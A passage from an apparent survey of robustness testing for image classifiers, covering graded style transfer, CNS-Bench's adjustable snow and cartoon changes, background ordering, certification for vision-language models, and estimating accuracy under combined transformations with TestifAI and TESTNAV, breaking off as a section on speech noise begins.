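where D is the decoder. Suppose a map contains the values 2 and 4, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the painting's map has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. At full strength the values become 8 and 12, and at s = 0.25 they are 3.5 and 6.

At s = 0 the decoder receives the photograph's own feature maps, so it outputs D(F), a reconstruction of the photograph. The encoder has discarded some fine detail, which the decoder can only replace with something plausible, so small lettering or fur may come out smeared. If a tester puts the original photograph at the start of the curve, the change at the first step includes both this damage and the effect of the style.

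The remedy, as for JPEG compression in ImageNet-C, is to start the curve at the reconstruction. Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" is 0.96 on the photograph, 0.88 on the reconstruction and 0.50 at s = 0.5. Encoding and decoding then account for a drop of 0.08, and the style accounts for a further 0.38. The results should include the 0.08 too, because if the classifier already gets the reconstruction wrong, the curve reveals little about the original photograph.

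A tester could instead blend the pixels of the original and the fully restyled picture. Strength zero then returns the original exactly, but the halfway picture is one image laid over the other rather than a photograph with half the painting's style.

### What restyled photographs revealed

In 2019, Geirhos and co-authors used this method to make Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. Restyling replaces the texture of a dog's coat but largely preserves its outline. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right answer among its top five for about 93 per cent of ordinary photographs but only 16 per cent of restyled ones. By the same measure, a ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs scored 79 per cent on restyled photographs and 83 per cent on ordinary ones. Restyling therefore left enough information to classify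 most of the photographs, but the first network had learned to depend on features that restyling changed.

A second experiment suggested that the ordinary ResNet-50 relied mainly on texture. The researchers combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named one of the two objects, people named the one that supplied the shape 96 per cent of the time. The ordinary ResNet-50 did so 22 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent after training on Stylized-ImageNet.

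Stylized-ImageNet applies style transfer only at full strength, so it shows that texture matters to the network but not how much the texture has to change to alter the network's answer. A graded version could show the strength at which the answer for a cat image given elephant texture changes from "cat" to "elephant".

### Adjustable snow and cartoons

*CNS-Bench* builds a strength scale for 14 generated changes: eight styles, such as cartoon and tattoo, and six conditions, such as snow, fog and sandstorm. It generates pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0, a *diffusion model*. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching a text prompt remains. A number called the seed fixes the initial noise, so the same seed and prompt give the same picture.

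A simple approach would be to request "a picture of a dog" and then "a picture of a dog in heavy snow" with the same seed. This gives two points with nothing in between, and the second picture may show the dog in a different pose. The researchers instead train an *adapter*, a small set of corrections Δ to the model's weights θ. At slider setting s, the model uses the weights

θ + s·Δ.

During training, the adapter learns to push the model towards pictures of the dog in snow when the prompt mentions only the dog. The researchers keep the adapter off for the first quarter of the noise-removal steps, which preserves the layout, then turn it on for the rest. They trained a separate adapter for each combination of the 14 changes and 100 ImageNet classes. These 1,400 adapters took around 2,000 GPU hours.

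At s = 0 the corrections vanish, and the model generates the same picture as it would without the adapter. The identity value is therefore exact, but the curve starts from a generated picture instead of a photograph. To bring the generated pictures closer to photographs, the researchers had the model learn a new "word" for each class from ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 then recognised 74 per cent of the unshifted pictures, compared with 68 per cent of those made with ordinary prompts.

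The slider runs from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, so dividing the setting by 2.5 gives a strength between 0 and 1. Two checks in the *CNS-Bench* supplement show how hard it is to choose the upper limit.

| Slider setting | Change clearly visible (% of pictures) | Object still clearly recognisable (% of pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24 | 98 |
| 1.5 | 49 | 92 |
| 2.0 | 76 | 84 |
| 2.5 | 84 | 71 |

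The last column covers only snow and cartoon pictures. The researchers first removed every series whose unshifted picture failed to match its class, and people then judged the borderline pictures. At 1.0, most pictures barely test the change. At 2.5, three in ten no longer clearly show the object, so a wrong answer may be due to the picture rather than the classifier.

A higher setting doesn't always produce a stronger change. In 73 per cent of cases, raising the slider by 0.5 increased an automatic measure of the change. Some of the exceptions may be errors in the measure, but a tester should not rely on snow increasing steadily along a single curve.

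### Removing pictures that lost their object

The benchmark therefore filters its pictures. The filter uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions that scores how well a picture matches a text, and DINOv2, a model trained on pictures alone. It makes four comparisons:

- the picture with the name of the object
- the picture with the name of the object and the change
- the picture with its own unshifted version, using CLIP
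- the same two pictures, using DINOv2

If two of the four similarities are too low, the filter discards the picture. On a hand-labelled set, it caught 88 per cent of the pictures that had lost their object and wrongly discarded 12 per cent of the others. A filter that used only CLIP's similarity between picture and text caught 90 per cent but wrongly discarded 36 per cent, including many of the difficult pictures that a robustness test needs. In a final check of 300 benchmark pictures, people found three that no longer showed the object.

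The benchmark keeps only starting pictures that pass at every setting, which left 32,028 of 70,000, or 46 per cent. The points on an accuracy curve are therefore comparable, because they all use the same starting pictures. But pictures that pass even with the heaviest snow probably show objects that are easier to recognise than average, so the benchmark may understate how much accuracy drops. A ResNet-50 gets 91 per cent of the unshifted pictures right, compared with 80 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs, although the choice of 100 classes also contributes to this difference.

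The filter may also favour some of the models under test. The researchers left ImageNet-trained models out of the filter to avoid this bias, but the benchmark also evaluates versions of CLIP and DINOv2, and the filter is more likely to discard pictures in which these models fail to recognise the object.

### Failure points and what averages hide

For each starting picture, *CNS-Bench* records the *failure point*, the lowest tested setting at which a classifier gives a wrong answer. If a dog is classified correctly up to 1.0 and wrongly at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5. The classifier first fails somewhere between those two settings, and a tester can narrow the range by using the published adapters to generate a picture at 1.25. The failure point doesn't show whether the classifier is correct again at a higher setting.

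Failures increased gradually with snow, but with the cartoon style most occurred around a strength of 1.5. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's "comic book" class may be one reason, since a classifier might switch to it once a picture looks enough like a cartoon. If so, the jump is partly due to the list of labels, and counting the "comic book" answers would show how much.

The benchmark tested more than 40 classifiers. Two of them, a ResNet-34 and a large version of CLIP, had the same average accuracy over all six settings, in per cent:

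| Model | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 91 | 91 | 90 | 86 | 82 | 75 | 86 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 | 86 |

ResNet-34 is the better choice for mild changes and CLIP for strong ones, although the filter may have helped CLIP. Rankings also changed within single styles. With the painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT), which processes a picture as a set of patches, did better than four other designs at a low setting but worse at high ones.

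For an overall ranking, the benchmark uses the relative corruption error from ImageNet-C, in which lower is better and AlexNet scores 1. Five designs of comparable size, all trained on the same pictures, scored as follows:

| Model | Design | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | state-space model | 0.574 |
| DeiT3 | transformer, newer training method | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional network | 0.686 |
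| ResNet-152 | convolutional network | 0.790 |
| ViT | transformer, standard training | 0.926 |

The researchers conclude that state-space models, which process the patches as a sequence, are more robust than the other designs. The evidence is thin, because they tested only one such model and its lead over DeiT3 is just 0.036. The two transformers differ from each other by far more, 0.316, largely because of how they were trained. The ranking also depends on the measure, since ConvNeXt ranked above DeiT3 after the researchers corrected for accuracy on ordinary photographs.

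The result for *self-supervised* training, in which a network first learns from pictures without labels, is better supported. Three such methods, MAE, MoCo v3 and DINOv1, scored 0.732, 0.669 and 0.636 with the same transformer design that scored 0.926 after ordinary training on the same pictures. The DINOv1 score is doubtful because the *CNS-Bench* supplement gives 0.676 and lists the same accuracy for DINOv1 at 2.0 and 2.5, where every other model loses at least three points. The other two methods still outperform ordinary training, but DINOv1's first place depends on the doubtful score.

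None of this establishes how a slider setting relates to real weather. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of photographs with labelled difficulties such as weather. On generated pictures of the same kinds of objects, its accuracy stayed at about 95 per cent up to a setting of 1.5 and then fell. On real photographs it was 70 per cent in snow, 66 in rain and 63 in fog, lower than at any slider setting. The real photographs also differ from the generated ones in quality and in how much of the object is visible, which probably explains part of the gap. The fog figure is based on only 24 photographs, so it is uncertain by about 10 points.

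Training on the generated pictures raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions, from 27 to 38 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by two points. The generated styles therefore have something useful in common with real ones, even if their scale doesn't correspond to anything outside the model.

### Curves through a generative model's internal space

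The directions in *CNS-Bench* come from text prompts. A tester can also use directions inside the generative model itself. Many such models draw a picture from a short list of numbers, and similar lists give similar pictures. Inouye and colleagues trace test curves through this *latent space*:

t → G(z₀ + t·v),

where G is the generative model, z₀ is the list for the starting picture and v is the direction. The path is a straight line through the lists of numbers, but the picture can change its slant, thickness and shape all at once. Negative entries in v cause no difficulty here, because each number can go up or down.

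Whether t = 0 returns the original picture depends on the model. A *normalising flow* consists entirely of reversible steps, so it can recover the original exactly. A *variational autoencoder* compresses the picture into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, which gives only an approximation. In that case, as with style transfer, the curve should start at the reconstruction.

The researchers trained an autoencoder with ten latent variables on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network to classify the digits. Starting from a 1, they ran the same three searches as for the stop sign. The most constant direction kept the digit's basic shape. The least constant direction added curves and loops, and the score for "1" dropped steeply. The least monotonic direction turned the 1 into other digits, such as 5 and 3, and the score for "1" went up and down.

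A classifier is working correctly if it stops answering "1" when the picture has changed to a 5. The utility measures only changes in the score for the original label, so a search can rank this correct response as highly as a failure. The paper suggests keeping inputs realistic by excluding curves that would be rare in the training data, but that wouldn't help here because a neat 5 is an ordinary digit.

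Human labels for the pictures along the curve would help show whether the classifier has made a mistake. Suppose that across three pictures the score for "1" falls from 0.98 to 0.40 to 0.02 while the score for "5" rises from 0 to 0.45 to 0.97. The classifier has made no mistake if people read the pictures as a 1, an unclear digit and a 5, but it has if they still read the middle one as a 1. Such a curve is useful for comparing where people and the classifier switch from one digit to the other, but it is a poor measure of how well the classifier recognises a 1.

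### Putting backgrounds in order

The backgrounds a dog might appear against, such as a lawn, a street or a kitchen, have no natural order. Liao and Chen, in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* (2025), order backgrounds by how closely they relate to the original scene. An earlier version of the paper, by Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022), explains that when a model fails on a rotated image, the tester can judge whether the angle is a likely one. Testing with randomly chosen backgrounds gives only an average, which doesn't show whether the failures involve plausible scenes.

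The method works as follows:

1. A program that recognises scenes lists keywords for the photograph, such as "sky" and "tree".
2. A network of associations, built from a large image collection, adds related keywords. The link from one keyword to another has a weight equal to the share of images with the first that also contain the second. If 400 of 1,000 images with a tree also contain water, the link from "tree" to "water" has a weight of 0.4.
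3. The program repeats this with the new keywords, which leads to less closely related scenes.
4. It picks 32 backgrounds by keyword, cuts out the object and pastes it into each one.
5. A separate image-similarity measure gives the distance between each new picture and the original.

The backgrounds come from a collection of 20,000 scenes that contain none of the objects the classifiers had to recognise. The researchers decided against a diffusion model because it sometimes added such objects, for example fish when they asked for the sea.

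The distance puts the backgrounds in order, but there is no picture halfway between a lawn and a kitchen, and two scenes at the same distance can otherwise have nothing in common. A drop in the score at one distance may therefore come from a particular object in the scene, such as a sofa. Only an average over many photographs shows the effect of distance itself. Cutting and pasting can also leave visible edges that the original photograph doesn't have. To separate this effect from that of the new background, a tester could paste the dog onto a second, very similar lawn and use that picture as the starting point.

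Liao and Chen trained 250 classifiers on nine groups of ImageNet classes. For each classifier, they made plots like those in *ML4ML*, but compared backgrounds at different distances instead of pictures at different angles. They then asked three machine-learning practitioners to judge the plots. Four classifiers had the same ordinary accuracy and the same worst-case accuracy, yet the practitioners passed one, called one borderline and failed two. One of the failed classifiers gave wrong answers with high confidence.

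The researchers compared their method with other ways of choosing backgrounds. They measured variety by *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that the test pictures activate. The second column shows how well the practitioners agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Choice of backgrounds | Neuron coverage | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.681 | 0.384 | 0.491 |
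| Most similar | 0.133 | 0.906 | 0.232 |
| Evenly spaced distances | 0.667 | 0.531 | 0.591 |
| Keywords chosen with CLIP | 0.591 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Keywords from associations | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.650 |

The table is good evidence against using random backgrounds or using only the most similar ones. The lead over CLIP is less convincing because the combined score weights two unrelated measures equally. Three people can also agree on a wrong verdict, so their agreement doesn't establish accuracy.

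### Certificates for changes described in words

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* works without new pictures, which all the methods so far need. It applies to models such as CLIP, which convert pictures and texts into *embeddings*, lists of numbers scaled to length 1. To classify a picture, the model compares the picture's embedding with those of prompts such as "a photo of a gyoza" and picks the label whose prompt has the most similar embedding.

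To define a change, the tester writes two prompts that differ only in the attribute, for example "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane. The method splits the picture's embedding into a part within this plane and a remainder w at right angles to it, then rotates the first part towards the second prompt:

γ(φ) = r · (cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + w.

Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane, r is the length of the part of the embedding in that plane, and φ is the angle. At the starting angle, the formula returns the picture's embedding exactly, so the identity value introduces no reconstruction defects.

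For any two labels, the difference between their similarities to the rotated embedding has the form

A·cos φ + B·sin φ + C.

The answer can change only where such a difference is zero, and a program can solve for those angles. Suppose A = 0.06, B = −0.08 and C = 0.02 for "gyoza" against "samosa", and φ runs from 10 to 70 degrees. The difference reaches zero at 48.4 degrees, which is 64 per cent of the way through the range. If no other label scores as high, the answer is "gyoza" before that point and "samosa" after it. Unlike smoothing certificates, this result requires no random copies and has no chance of error.

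In one of the paper's examples, the model's label for a photograph of gyoza stays the same up to 0.77 of the range towards "triangular" and throughout the range towards "on a plate". Towards "soft", the label changes to "dumplings" at 0.63, which is hardly a mistake, since gyoza are dumplings.

The guarantee covers only embeddings, and a real photograph of triangular gyoza may have an embedding that lies off the calculated path. The paper allows for this with a margin δ. If the answer's lead over each other label is large enough, the answer is certain for every embedding within a distance δ of the path. But the tester has to choose δ, and the paper doesn't estimate how large it needs to be for real photographs.

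The researchers compared their text-based path with one fitted to the embeddings of actual picture sequences. They measured the share of each path's range over which the answer stayed the same, then took the difference between the two shares. For the viewpoint of cars, the average difference was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 31.7 for a simpler method that draws a straight line between two pictures. For the background of aircraft, the text-based path was slightly worse than the straight line, at 14.9 points against 13.0. The difference was 11.0 points when a reference photograph, instead of text, set the end of the range.

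For real photographs, the comparison is partly circular, because the vision-language model itself ordered the pictures. The paper acknowledges that some differences of zero are also uninformative, since they can occur when the answer never changes along the reference sequence. The certificate is a fast and exact way to find changes worth testing, but a tester still needs pictures of triangular gyoza to find out whether the model fails on them.

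### Detecting which change was applied

A flat response curve may suggest that a model didn't register a change. Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Substance or Style* (2023) by trying to identify the change from the embedding alone. They applied 30 transformations, including blur, noise, text overlays and style transfer, to ImageNet pictures and kept the untouched pictures as a 31st class, "Identity". They computed embeddings with six existing models and trained a small network, called a *probe*, to predict the class from an embedding. They left the six models unchanged, so the probe could use only information already in the embeddings.

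A second test used ten broader classes, again including "Identity". Some of the styles and kinds of noise appeared only after training, so the probe had to recognise them as new examples of a familiar type. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Embedding | 31 classes | Ten classes | New kinds of noise | New styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.5 | 91.0 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| ALIGN | 96.7 | 89.2 | 85.7 | 69.6 |
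| CAN | 98.3 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 49.3 |
| SimCLR | 93.1 | 87.3 | 59.6 | 54.3 |
| MAE | 97.7 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 28.9 |
| Trained with ImageNet labels | 94.1 | 79.1 | 61.1 | 41.9 |

CLIP and ALIGN, which learned from pictures paired with text, were best at recognising new styles. MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, was best at new kinds of noise and worst at new styles. Many of the errors in this second test were changed pictures labelled "Identity".

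The embeddings must also contain some information about strength. Three of the transformations (motion blur, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise) each had a weaker and a stronger class. A probe that could not tell them apart would have to guess on 6 of the 31 classes and could reach at most about 90 per cent accuracy. The probes exceeded this on all six embeddings.

Rashtchian and colleagues found that embeddings with more information about the transformations were no less robust to transformed images. A flat response curve therefore doesn't show that the embedding lacks information about blur or style. The information may be present without affecting the answer, and a different task built on the same embedding could depend on it.

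The "Identity" class also suggests training a probe to distinguish original photographs from the reconstructions that replace them at zero strength. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the model's embedding differs systematically between the two, and a curve that starts from the original would include that difference in the style's apparent effect.

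## Combined transformations: estimating many combinations from few tests

Most of the tests so far apply one transformation at a time, but a photograph taken on a wet night may show blur, noise and poor light all at once. Testing such combinations soon requires a lot of computation. Five transformations, each absent or at one of three severity levels, give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations when applied in a fixed order. Testing them all on 10,000 photographs would take more than 10 million classifications.

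Multiplying 1,024 by the 120 possible orders would overstate the number of different tests, because order only matters among the transformations that are active.

| Active transformations | Combinations in one order | Possible orders | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| 3 | 270 | 6 | 1,620 |
| 4 | 405 | 24 | 9,720 |
| 5 | 243 | 120 | 29,160 |
| Total | 1,024 | | 40,696 |

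Even if the transformations are always applied in the same order, 918 of the 1,024 combinations involve three or more of them. If a tester could predict the results for these from the results for the other 106, about nine tests in ten would be unnecessary.

### Interactions

If transformations don't affect one another, the accuracy lost by combining them is the sum of the losses from each one alone. The *interaction* of a combination is the difference between the actual loss and this predicted loss. Suppose a classifier gets 90 per cent of unaltered photographs right, 80 per cent with blur, 75 per cent with noise and 50 per cent with both. The single losses are 10 and 15 points, so the predicted loss is 25 points. The actual loss is 40, so the interaction is 15 points.

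Adding losses can predict a negative accuracy when the losses are large. Two losses of 60 points from a baseline of 90 per cent, for example, would predict −30 per cent. Multiplying the fractions of accuracy that each transformation preserves avoids this. Blur preserves 80/90 of the accuracy and noise 75/90, so together they should leave 90 × 80/90 × 75/90, or 66.7 per cent. The interaction is then 16.7 points instead of 15, so a tester who reports an interaction should also state which rule was used to predict the combined accuracy.

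A combination can also reduce accuracy less than predicted. Blurring a noisy picture averages away some of the noise, although noise added after the blur remains intact. The drop in accuracy is also smaller if blur and noise make the model fail on the same difficult pictures, because each picture counts as only one failure.

### Predicting combinations from pairs

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, run every test with up to two transformations and estimate the rest. They call this *partial tomography*, after the technique of reconstructing an object from its projections. It works as follows:

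1. The tester chooses the transformations and severity levels that suit the model's use. For example, the range of a camera's lens can set the limit for zoom.
2. A single test applies one combination, such as blur at level 2 and contrast at level 4, to the pictures in the test set. Its *robustness score* is the model's accuracy on them.
3. The program runs all tests with no, one or two active transformations.
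4. From the results, a random forest of 100 trees learns to predict the model's chance of a right answer from the severity levels. It then estimates the score of every untested combination.
5. The tester can ask for the average score over any region, such as "zoom above 2, or brightness at 5 with blur at 1".

Three transformations with six levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations. The program tests 91 and estimates the other 125, which reduces the number of tests by 58 per cent. With four transformations, it tests 171 of 1,296 combinations.

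The paper also describes a simpler rule for transformations that act independently, which is to multiply their scores. If three transformations score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the combination should score 0.504. A statistical test on the measured pairs checks whether the rule holds. But the rule doesn't divide by the accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it counts the model's ordinary errors several times. If a model gets 82 per cent of unaltered pictures right and three harmless changes each leave it at 82, the rule predicts 55 per cent for the combination. Dividing each score by the unaltered accuracy, as in the example of blur and noise, corrects this.

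The random forest doesn't assume independence, but its predictions are averages of measured results, so they can't fall below the lowest measured score. If accuracy is 40 per cent under the worst measured pair of transformations and 15 per cent when a third is added, the forest still predicts at least 40 per cent. It therefore probably overestimates accuracy under the harshest combinations. The direction of the prediction errors reported in the paper is unclear, because its formula makes overestimates positive while its text describes positive errors as underestimates.

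### How accurate the estimates are

Arif and colleagues tested the method on five models. To check the estimates, they also ran all 216 combinations of the three transformations listed for each model.

| Data | Model | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Transformations | Model calls saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-5 | 98.4 | brightness, zoom, motion blur | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.7 | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 61.6 |
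| Street scenes | YOLOv11 | 82.2 | shift, scaling, contrast | 73.2 |
| German traffic signs | convolutional network | 97.6 | darkening, video transmission errors, blur | 83 |
| Pairs of questions | RoBERTa | 91.2 | synonyms, typing errors, contractions | 58 |

The savings above 58 per cent come from stopping tests early. The program classifies 100 pictures at a time and stops once the accuracy of recent batches differs by less than half a percentage point. Since the accuracy on 100 pictures is always a whole percentage, several batches in a row must have the same number of right answers for a test to stop early. This is common when a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, and rare when its accuracy is close to 50 per cent, which may explain why the extra savings vary so much.

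More than 90 per cent of the 216 estimates were within 10 points of the measured score. This figure overstates the method's accuracy on new combinations, because it includes the 91 whose scores were used to train the forest. If the estimates for those 91 were all within 10 points, then so were at least 83 per cent of the other 125. For CIFAR-10 and the question pairs, every estimate was within 5 points.

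The paper's main result is an error below 7 per cent for averages over many combinations. But in the region where all three transformations are at level 3 or higher, the largest error was 10.9 points. None of the 27 combinations in this region was in the training data, so it is the hardest test of the method and the best guide to how it performs on severe combinations.

The researchers also used measured three-way results to choose the forest's settings. A new user who tests only single transformations and pairs has no such results, so it would be sensible to run a few dozen randomly chosen three-way tests and compare their results with the predictions. The paper reports that adding some three-way tests to the training data improves the estimates.

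### Searching for damage that people can still see through

The combinations that lower accuracy the most may also make the pictures unrecognisable to people. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) therefore searches for combinations that lower accuracy a lot while changing the inputs little, and measures both quantities for each combination. The following figures are invented.

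| Combination | Loss of accuracy (points) | Similarity to the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 5 | 0.95 |
| Light blur and light noise | 20 | 0.85 |
| Strong brightening | 15 | 0.70 |
| Everything at maximum | 80 | 0.10 |

Light blur with light noise beats strong brightening because it lowers accuracy more and changes the pictures less. No combination beats any of the other three on both counts, so those three form the *Pareto front*. The front includes "everything at maximum" because no other combination lowers accuracy as much, even though the pictures may be unrecognisable. The tester still has to decide how similar the pictures must be to the originals, ideally using experiments with people.

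TESTNAV looks for the front with NSGA-II, a standard algorithm from 2002 that imitates evolution:

1. It tests 110 random combinations.
2. It creates new combinations by mixing the severity levels of existing ones and changing some of them slightly.
3. It ranks old and new combinations together, with those that no other combination beats at the top. Among combinations of equal rank, it prefers those that differ most from their neighbours in damage and similarity, so that mild and severe cases both survive.
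4. It keeps the best 110 and repeats the process until it reaches a set number of proposals.

The image experiment used CaiT-S36, a vision transformer, which classified 86.7 per cent of 10,000 small photographs correctly. The researchers altered the photographs with speckle noise, glass blur, brightness changes and pixelation, and tested all 1,296 combinations to find the true front.

When they measured similarity with SSIM, which compares the local structure of each picture with its original, the front held 27 combinations. Nine used one transformation, twelve used two, and six used three or four. Testing only single transformations would therefore have missed two thirds of the front. When they switched to Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the altered collection as a whole with the originals, the front again held 27 combinations, but 14 used three transformations and only four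 used one. The list of most informative failures thus depends heavily on the similarity measure.

Neither measure replaces human judgement. In experiments with *TestifAI*, Arif and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 pictures were identifiable while others with the same KID score were not.

### How well the search works

The researchers scored each search by the share of the front it had found, averaged over the whole run. A search that found the whole front immediately would score close to 1, and testing in random order scores about 0.5.

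| Search | SSIM | KID |
|---|---|---|
| TESTNAV | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| Greedy search | 0.557 | 0.464 |
| Genetic search with a single score | 0.540 | 0.552 |
| Random order | 0.510 | 0.503 |

With SSIM, TESTNAV found a combination on the front after about 384 tests on average, compared with 635 in random order. The greedy and genetic searches rated each combination by the lower of its damage and similarity on a common scale, so they concentrated on the middle of the front rather than its ends.

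The advantage did not carry over reliably to other data. Across six settings with text and program code, TESTNAV came first once, greedy search three times and the genetic search twice. To find the complete front, TESTNAV had to test between 35.8 and 89.3 per cent of all combinations, so in the worst case it saved little. The researchers had also tuned TESTNAV through 5,120 trial runs on the same data, which required already knowing the true front that the search is meant to find.

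They also tried searching for one goal at a time. Searching only for damage did worse than random order, with scores from 0.185 to 0.384, because it led to ruined inputs. Searching only for similarity scored between 0.612 and 0.771. TESTNAV never scored above 0.730, so similarity alone did better in at least one setting. This weakens the paper's conclusion that a search needs both goals.

A tester could combine the two methods. A forest trained on singles and pairs can estimate both similarity and accuracy, so 171 tests would give a rough front for all 1,296 combinations. The tester could then run only the combinations near that front. Neither paper includes this experiment.

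### Attacks that choose the strength and the order

Both methods use whole severity levels and a fixed order. Earlier research on attacks had fewer restrictions. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang attacked ImageNet classifiers with 24 transformations, one at a time. A common approach, adjusting the transformation in the direction that raises the model's error fastest, worked poorly because the error rises and falls repeatedly as the strength increases. They instead tried 50 random settings for each picture and kept the worst. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 68.4 per cent on unaltered pictures to an average of 21.4 per cent.

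The attack by Hsiung and colleagues learns the most damaging order of transformations and also searches for their strengths. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet as the attack uses more transformations.

| Transformations available to the attack | Ordinary training | Training against combined attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8 | 48.2 |
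| Hue, saturation, rotation | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| The same and brightness | 25.8 | 42.2 |
| The same and contrast | 21.1 | 38.9 |

In a separate comparison with all five transformations, the ordinary model scored 31.2 per cent when they were applied in random order and 20.6 per cent when they were applied in the learned order. A grid that tests only one order can't show such a difference.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, also let the attack repeat a transformation. The total change must stay within the original limits, so an attack that rotates twice may turn the picture by at most 5 degrees each time instead of 10 degrees once. They searched for sequences with NSGA-II, and the attack's success rate against a hardened CIFAR-10 model rose from 35.5 to 49.1 per cent. Some of this gain may come from the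 extra blur that repeated rotation causes.

These attacks can also change an image so much that its original label no longer applies. Sun and colleagues let hue shift all the way around the colour wheel, which can make an orange look like a lime.

### Training against several transformations

Sehwag and colleagues found a simple defence, which was to alter each picture during training with one randomly chosen transformation at a random strength. Average accuracy under the 24 attacks rose from 21.4 to 50.0 per cent, and they saw no loss on unaltered pictures. The comparison is somewhat generous to the defence, because the original model was trained without any altered pictures, whereas ordinary training usually includes a few simple changes.

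Hsiung and colleagues trained a model on the combined attacks. It kept 38.9 per cent accuracy under all five transformations, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 16 points below the ordinary model's. Most of this loss probably arose because they started from a model already hardened against small pixel patterns. A comparable model with only that hardening scored 62.4 per cent on unaltered pictures, so the additional training may have lowered accuracy by only two or three points.

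### Choosing between a grid and a search

Testing the full grid is often practical. Four transformations with six levels each and 1,000 pictures require 1.3 million classifications, which take less than four hours at 100 pictures per second. The tester can then see every interaction and the worst combination on the grid. If the full grid is too large, a forest trained on the results for single transformations and pairs gives a reasonable overview.

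A fixed list can also be enough when the tester knows which changes occur together. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025) applies 15 joint disturbances of sound and picture at five severity levels, for 75 tests. Its "concert" disturbance, for example, varies the brightness of the video and adds loud music.

A search is more useful when strengths are continuous, the order of transformations can vary, or there are too many transformations for a grid. It can find failures between two severity levels, unless it is restricted to those levels, as TESTNAV is. It is also the natural choice for testing against a deliberate attacker, who needs only one combination that works.

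### Why a worst case is not a failure rate

Suppose that a model errs on 5 per cent of randomly altered pictures, and that its errors on any one picture are independent. The chance that it is right on all of 50 random alterations of a picture is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. Its accuracy is therefore 95 per cent under a single random change but about 8 per cent under the worst of 50. Real errors tend to fall on the same difficult pictures, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

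The frequency of failure also depends on how often each combination occurs:

failure rate = sum over all combinations of (how often it occurs × error rate under it).

Suppose a search finds that heavy blur combined with heavy noise causes errors in 90 per cent of the pictures that have both, but only one picture in 1,000 does. This combination adds 0.09 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Light rain that affects one picture in five and causes errors in 10 per cent of those adds 2 points.

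Random sampling estimates this rate directly. To be within ψ of the true rate with confidence 1 − φ, a tester needs at least

n = ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

independent draws. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use this formula to estimate how often an attack pattern still works after random transformations. For an accuracy of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, it gives 738 draws. For an accuracy of 1 point, it gives 18,445. The number doesn't depend on how many combinations exist, so 738 random pairs of a photograph and a combination are enough even when a full grid would need 10 million classifications. But the draws must follow the frequencies in actual use, and a single rate doesn't show which combinations cause the failures.

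The failures a search finds are not such a sample. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) explains why for searches like TESTNAV's. On a plot of two measures, the failures usually fill an area, while the Pareto front is only a line along its edge. The search moves towards that line and leaves much of the area unexplored.

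In tests on an automated parking system and a classifier of handwritten digits, NSGA-II covered the failing inputs no better than random testing, and it did worse on the digits. Changes that made the search more varied roughly halved the gap between the two methods on average, but random testing remained at least as good.

A tester who needs both a worst case and a failure rate therefore has to run either a full grid or both a search and a random sample. The grid's advantage is that its results remain usable when conditions change. If the cameras move to a rainier city, the tester only has to update the frequency of each combination in the formula and doesn't have to test the model again.

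## Speech recordings and medical scans: families taken from how data are recorded

A microphone picks up traffic as well as the speaker, and a scanner set to a lower X-ray dose produces a grainier picture. Audio engineers and medical physicists measured such faults long before anyone used them to test machine learning models, so the strength of the change often has an established measure, such as decibels of noise or a fraction of the normal dose. Recorded signals therefore meet the conditions for a natural family more easily than painting styles do. Inouye and colleagues give adding white noise (an even hiss) to an audio file as one example of a meaningful transformation.

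### Noise in decibels

The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( speech power / noise power ) = 20 · log₁₀( speech amplitude / noise amplitude ).

The two forms agree because power grows with the square of amplitude. Solving for the noise gives

noise amplitude = speech amplitude × 10^(−SNR/20).

| SNR (dB) | Noise amplitude (speech = 1) | Noise power (speech = 1) |
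|---|---|---|
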